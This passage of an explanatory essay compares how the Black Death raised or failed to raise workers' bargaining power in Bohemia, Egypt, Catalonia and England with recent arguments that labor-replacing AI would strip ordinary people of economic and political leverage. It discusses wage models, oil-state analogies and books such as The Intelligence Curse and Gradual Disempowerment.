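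The best statistical test comes from Bohemia, in today's Czech Republic. Klein and Ogilvie's *Was Domar Right?* examines 11,349 serf villages in 1757 and finds that lords coerced more labor where land was plentiful relative to workers. The relationship was much stronger when animal labor was counted along with human labor, and it weakened as land became more abundant. All the villages belonged to one society where serfdom was already legal, so the study is good evidence that scarce labor makes lords use such powers more heavily, but it cannot show that scarce labor gives them those powers.

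### Egypt

Plague reached Alexandria in 1347, a year before it reached England, and returned about 28 times between 1349 and 1517. An outbreak in 1430 killed roughly 90,000 people in Cairo, and another in 1460 killed roughly 70,000. Yet *Plague Depopulation and Irrigation Decay in Medieval Egypt* (Borsch, 2014) argues that survivors did not get the cheaper food and higher wages seen in Europe.

Egyptian farmland, unlike English farmland, needed constant maintenance to stay usable. The Nile flooded every summer, and villagers had to clear canals and repair dikes to spread the water over their land and hold it there. When too few villagers remained to do the work, canals silted up and fields dried out or turned salty. In the delta province of al-Buhayra, plowland became pasture, and power shifted from peasants to Bedouin herders. In the earlier wage formula, if 40% of workers die and 40% of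 usable land is lost with them, land per worker stays the same, so there is no reason for wages to rise.

Egypt's landholding system made recovery harder. Borsch, in *The Black Death in Egypt and England* (2005), treats landholding as the main reason the two countries fared so differently, although their economies had been of similar size before the plague. The Mamluks, the military elite who ruled Egypt, mostly lived in Cairo and held rights to village revenue, which the sultan could reassign. They therefore had less reason than English lords to repair distant canals or compete for villagers. The book contrasts this centralized, urban system with the local, rural one in England, where the economy had recovered by 1500.

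Whether wages actually fell is disputed. Borsch's comparison with England has them falling, but Pamuk and Shatzmiller (2014), in *Plagues, Wages, and Economic Change in the Islamic Middle East, 700–1500*, conclude that they rose sharply and stayed high. Their evidence for the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries consists of about a dozen observations of unskilled urban pay. At 25 working days a month, their estimates for Cairo imply the following:

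| Year | Monthly wage (gold dinars) | A day's pay in wheat (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1323 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| 1385 | 2.7 | 8.9 |
| 1430 | 2.6 | 5.6 |
| 1480 | 2.6 | 6.6 |

Measured in wheat, a laborer's pay rose by about a quarter and then fell below its level before the plague. The later fall would be smaller for a worker who spent much on meat or beans, because their prices rose less. This pattern is consistent with an early gain from scarce labor that the decay of irrigation later wiped out, but a dozen observations are too few to establish it. The wages are also from Cairo, so they don't measure what happened to peasants, who had to live with the damaged canals.

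### How scarcity became bargaining power

Scarcity helped workers most where they could leave, where another employer would take them, and where the state could not bring them back. Russia shows why the last condition matters. Its peasants were moving in large numbers and its magnates were bidding for them, much as English lords did, until the government, which needed its soldiers fed, stopped both. The English government also wanted controls, but it relied on local people who often did not want to enforce them.

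Domar offered a guess about why English landowners did not push harder. The plague killed a larger share of tenants on some estates than on others. Lords who had lost most of their tenants would have welcomed other lords' serfs, at least for a while, and only those who had lost few would have wanted all serfs to stay where they were. The lords might have united if their losses had been more even.

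The Catalan parliament, which represented landlords, clergy and rich townsmen, restricted peasants' movement with apparent success into the early fifteenth century. Peasants responded by raising armies, and after decades of conflict the Sentence of Guadalupe of 1486 gave them personal freedom and secure possession of their land, including vacant farms they had taken over. They received no significant help from the towns. Collective force could therefore make up for peasants' weak individual outside options, though most large peasant revolts of the period failed.

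In *After the Black Death* (2007), Cohn compared the labor laws of England, France, Provence, Aragon, Castile, the Low Countries and the Italian city-states. The laws differed so much, even among neighboring Italian cities, that he could not explain them by the supply of labor or the type of government. He attributed them to elites' fear of newly assertive workers and to the general anxiety that followed mass death. The laws are therefore poor evidence of how scarce labor was in a given place, and their effect depended on enforcement.

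Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in *Why Nations Fail* (2012), call the Black Death a "critical juncture," an event that upsets a society's economic and political balance. They argue that such a shock can turn small differences into large ones. Eastern lords were slightly better organized and eastern towns slightly weaker in 1346, and by 1600 the two halves of Europe had very different institutions. This account is compatible with both Postan's emphasis on scarcity and Brenner's on power, but it is easier to apply in hindsight than to test, because one can nearly always find some small earlier difference between places that later diverged. The pollen evidence raises a more specific problem, because if farming in Poland hardly faltered after 1348, the shock itself was different there, and the origins of Polish serfdom may lie in the grain trade and politics of later centuries.

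## The argument that AI would end workers' leverage

Lords east and west of the Elbe competed for peasants, taxed them and bound them to the land, but every lord needed their labor. Some writers on AI expect machines to end this kind of dependence, and argue that once governments and companies no longer need ordinary people's work, those people will lose most of their influence.

### What writers on AI have argued

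In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) consider the effects of labor-replacing AI, meaning AI and robots that do nearly all paid tasks better, faster or more cheaply than people. They argue that labor is most people's "main lever of power." Governments build schools and roads because productive citizens pay more tax, and technology companies offer high salaries and free meals because skilled staff could otherwise leave. If the money came from AI instead, governments and companies would lose much of their reason to spend it on people. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

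Drago and Laine adapt the name "intelligence curse" from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with varied economies. The chapters that set out the problem compare AI with oil at length but never mention the Black Death. Their closest reference is to *The Great Leveler* (2017), in which historian Walter Scheidel argues that every large fall in inequality has come from total war, violent revolution, state collapse or a pandemic. Drago and Laine infer that governments are unlikely to equalize wealth by choice once AI has concentrated it.

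Scheidel's thesis that a pandemic can reduce inequality by making workers scarce could support a contrast with labor-replacing AI, which would make a substitute for workers abundant. In a VICE article linking the plague to automation, political scientist Andrew Latham said that scarce workers have the upper hand for a while, but that an employer who must pay them more will also ask whether a machine could do the job.

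*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which also does not mention the plague, describes two ways people keep institutions working roughly in their interest. People steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying to, because no economy, army or tax office has ever run without human work. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will slowly weaken both kinds of influence, even if no AI system ever seeks power.

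People are both the workers and the customers in the economy. Labor has received about 60% of US GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Workers spend their wages, so companies make what workers want. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce things for people. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people grow richer but control an ever smaller share of the economy, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy and people struggle to meet basic needs.

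Governments depend on citizens for taxes, administration and security. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose less by neglecting schools or restricting rights. Rulers have to allow for soldiers and police officers refusing orders, but automated forces would remove this restraint. These changes could also reinforce each other, since companies that profit from automation can use the money to influence law and public opinion.

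Writers who make this argument mostly leave the contrast with the Black Death implicit. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's coauthors, came close to stating it when he told 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization, that "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." But he was explaining why Western states had treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years, a period that begins long after the plague. Policy Circle's *AI oligarchy could break democracy's old bargain*, a column on the ideas of the Oxford political economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, goes back further, noting that even feudal lords needed peasants, clerks, smiths and soldiers. Benanav, in *Automation and the Future of Work*, quotes an earlier warning about an "automated feudalism" whose peasants would be "largely superfluous."

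Together these writings contain an argument with three premises:

1. Ordinary people have leverage because governments and employers need their work.
2. AI will replace nearly all of that work.
3. Nothing else will give people comparable leverage.

Drago and Laine offer the conclusion as a forecast of what happens if nobody intervenes, and they reject the idea that it is inevitable.

### Leverage from being needed

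English lords needed peasants as much in 1300 as in 1400, but the peasants of 1300 were poor because a lord could easily replace any one of them.

Early industrial Britain raises a similar difficulty. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that new technology brings broad prosperity only if it raises what an additional worker produces and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, applies this to the power loom, which displaced hand weavers. Productivity rose, but wages stagnated and working conditions got worse, even though the new factories could not run without workers.

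As a partial reply, Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies relied on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic human needs, which limited how badly rulers could treat their subjects. That limit still allowed great hardship, since the Great Famine killed many English peasants without bringing down their lords.

A better reply is that modern governments and employers need more from people than lords did. Lords mostly wanted field work, which many villagers could do, while a modern government is funded largely by taxes on skilled work, so it gains from good schools, fair courts and the freedom to try new things. Rulers also needed people for their armies. *The Intelligence Curse* takes an ancient example from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a study by MacInnes and colleagues of how competition shapes states. Bronze was so scarce that rulers could equip only a small elite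 of chariot-riding warriors. Iron allowed them to arm a large part of the population, after which power became less concentrated and inequality fell.

Peasants in 1300 were poor even though their lords needed their work, which shows that keeping people in work would not guarantee them good terms. But the argument about AI depends on a different claim, that people have little leverage when nobody needs their work. The example of medieval peasants cannot disprove that claim, because their work was needed.

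### Adding machines to the wage formula

Singularity Weblog's *From Mutual Dependence to Obsolescence* says AI would allow owners of capital to "create labor rather than hire it." In the formula for the plague's effect on wages, the wage is proportional to (T/L)^(1−b), where L is labor and T is land. The same formula can show AI's effect on wages in a modern economy if T stands for everything that workers need and AI does not supply, such as land, energy and minerals.

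If nine machines are added for each worker and each does the job as well as the worker, L rises tenfold. With b still at 0.5, the wage falls by 68%, to 0.32 of its original level (the square root of one-tenth). If T also grows tenfold, the wage stays the same. The table compares these cases with the plague, setting the original wage and output at 100.

| Case | Wage | Total output | People's labor share | Output lost if all people stop work |
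|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
| Plague kills 40% of workers | 129 | 77 | 50% | 100% |
| Labor grows tenfold, other inputs fixed | 32 | 316 | 5% | 5% |
| Labor and other inputs both grow tenfold | 100 | 1,000 | 5% | 5% |

In both machine cases, human and machine labor together still earn half of total income. But people do only a tenth of that labor, so they receive 5% of total income and the machines' owners receive the other 45%. If every person went on strike, the economy would lose a tenth of its labor and about 5% of its output. Unlike the plague, machines that can do any job make human workers dispensable, whether or not wages fall.

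The 68% fall depends on the assumptions behind it. With b at 0.7, the wage falls by half. A rise in general productivity would also make the fall smaller, but productivity would have to more than triple to offset it entirely when b is 0.5.

### Could wages fall below subsistence?

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Matthew Barnett argued that wages could fall below what people need to live on if artificial general intelligence (AGI) can replace people in every kind of job. If AI expands the supply of labor faster than the supply of land, factories and other inputs, the owners of those inputs will capture most of the gain, as landowners did in the crowded England of 1300. Competition could then push pay toward the cost of running an AI worker, which could be below human subsistence because AI doesn't need food. Drago and Laine report that Barnett guessed there was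 about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance before 2125.

Wages might rise for some time before falling. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), model an economy in which AI takes over one task after another. Kulveit and colleagues use a simplified version in which wages grow at first, then collapse shortly before the last tasks are automated. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, the share of tasks that only people can do drops quickly and then levels off, and wages fall sharply but later recover. Higher pay during the early years of automation would therefore be weak evidence against the argument.

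*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) is more optimistic about wages. In its model, AI can do every job, but each job uses computing power, which keeps growing but is always finite. A person's work is therefore worth something as long as it saves computing power. If replacing a nurse for a day took computing power that could otherwise produce $300 worth of goods, the nurse's work would be worth up to $300 a day.

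Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot end up below their level before AGI. A small but representative group of workers could move into a zone without AI and produce what such a group produced in the old economy. If their work were worth less than that in the economy with AI, the move would raise total output. But a competitive economy already arranges its workers to produce as much as possible, so their work there must be worth at least as much as it was before AGI.

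This result applies to wages as a whole, so individual workers could still lose a great deal. Once AI can do the last task that required a certain skill, the extra pay from that skill's scarcity disappears. The proof also depends on the assumption that people and compute are the only scarce inputs. But farmers in the zone would have to outbid AI companies for land. Restrepo acknowledges this but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. The two machine cases in the table differ on this point, and nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

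Restrepo is less hopeful about labor's place in the economy. If all work is essential to growth and AI can do all of it, output becomes:

Y = A·(Q + H)

In the formula for an economy with AGI, output is A(Q + H), where Q is the stock of compute, H is human work measured by the compute needed to replace it, and A is the output from each unit of compute. If Q is a hundred times H, labor gets about 1% of income, and its share approaches zero as Q keeps growing. Because compute and labor are added together, output without workers is still A·Q, whereas the formula for medieval farming multiplies land by labor, so output without workers is zero. Restrepo writes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working, but in a world with AGI "we would not be missed." Workers in that world might earn more than workers do now and still gain nothing by striking.

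### How much work could AI take over?

In April 2025 Drago and Laine cited a finding by the research organization METR that the length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling every seven months. The best models solved 4.4% of one set of real-world coding problems in 2023 and 49% by the beginning of 2025. Progress in coding is little evidence of progress in nursing or construction. Drago and Laine expect AI to replace office workers first and manual workers only when robots improve. They also list obstacles that could slow the process, including regulation, high costs and pressure from unions.

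Economists often object that comparative advantage would still give people work, because both sides gain when people do the jobs at which they are least inferior to machines. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that this is right in principle but ignores the trouble of employing people. If human workers are slow and unreliable compared with machines, hiring them could cost a company more than their work is worth, even at very low pay.

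Customers may also prefer people for some jobs. Restrepo suggests that hospitality and live performance could remain human because the economy can grow without automating them, though the cost of automating this work would limit its wages. Drago and Laine expect most parents to want human teachers, but argue that this preference would not keep schools funded, since a government with no use for educated workers would have little incentive to pay for them. Their argument assumes that voters could not force the government to fund schools.

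### Votes, ownership and the threat of revolt

Oil states offer some evidence on whether people can keep leverage that does not come from their work, because these states already raise much of their revenue without relying on citizens' labor. Drago and Laine report in *The Intelligence Curse* that oil provides about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They suggest watching for a similar shift toward taxes on AI companies. In 2022, all corporate taxes made up only 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

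Drago and Laine cite Norway as a country that escaped the resource curse. It invests its oil income in a public fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. But Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable and honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. They accept that good institutions can break the curse, but doubt that many countries have institutions as strong as Norway's.

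Duvenaud has less confidence in elections. People living on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, would have the time and motive to campaign constantly for more. Duvenaud expects this to make politics unstable, and thinks that governments that let citizens participate meaningfully could fall behind those that don't.

Wider ownership of AI might help. Restrepo proposes sharing the gains through a universal income, or treating compute as a public resource and distributing its returns. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution by the state would leave people dependent on a government that no longer needed them. They also cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who notes that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution despite all it owned. People could lose power without becoming poor. In highlights from the 80,000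 Hours interview, Duvenaud concedes that they might keep receiving a small share of an enormous machine economy.

Oman is a harder case for the argument, because Omanis gained a great deal from a government that had little need of their taxes. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014 each country had natural resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person, and each had been under the same autocrat since the 1970s. Oman's child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109 and most people there remained very poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that credible threats of revolt push oil-rich autocrats to build welfare states, and that this happened in Oman.

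Drago and Laine reply that such a government still has an incentive to neglect its people and can return to repression once the danger passes, much as Richard II revoked his promises to the rebels of 1381. They also expect AI to remove the danger, because better surveillance would let a state spot nearly every serious threat and cheap autonomous drones could defeat an armed uprising.

Their case against Oman as a model rests largely on this prediction about policing and weapons, which the economics of wages cannot settle. AI could also help protesters organize, although Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens use it that way. Until machines can replace soldiers and police officers, rulers will still need some people's cooperation. But they may need only a few people, and oil states already use their revenue to keep the military and other elites loyal.
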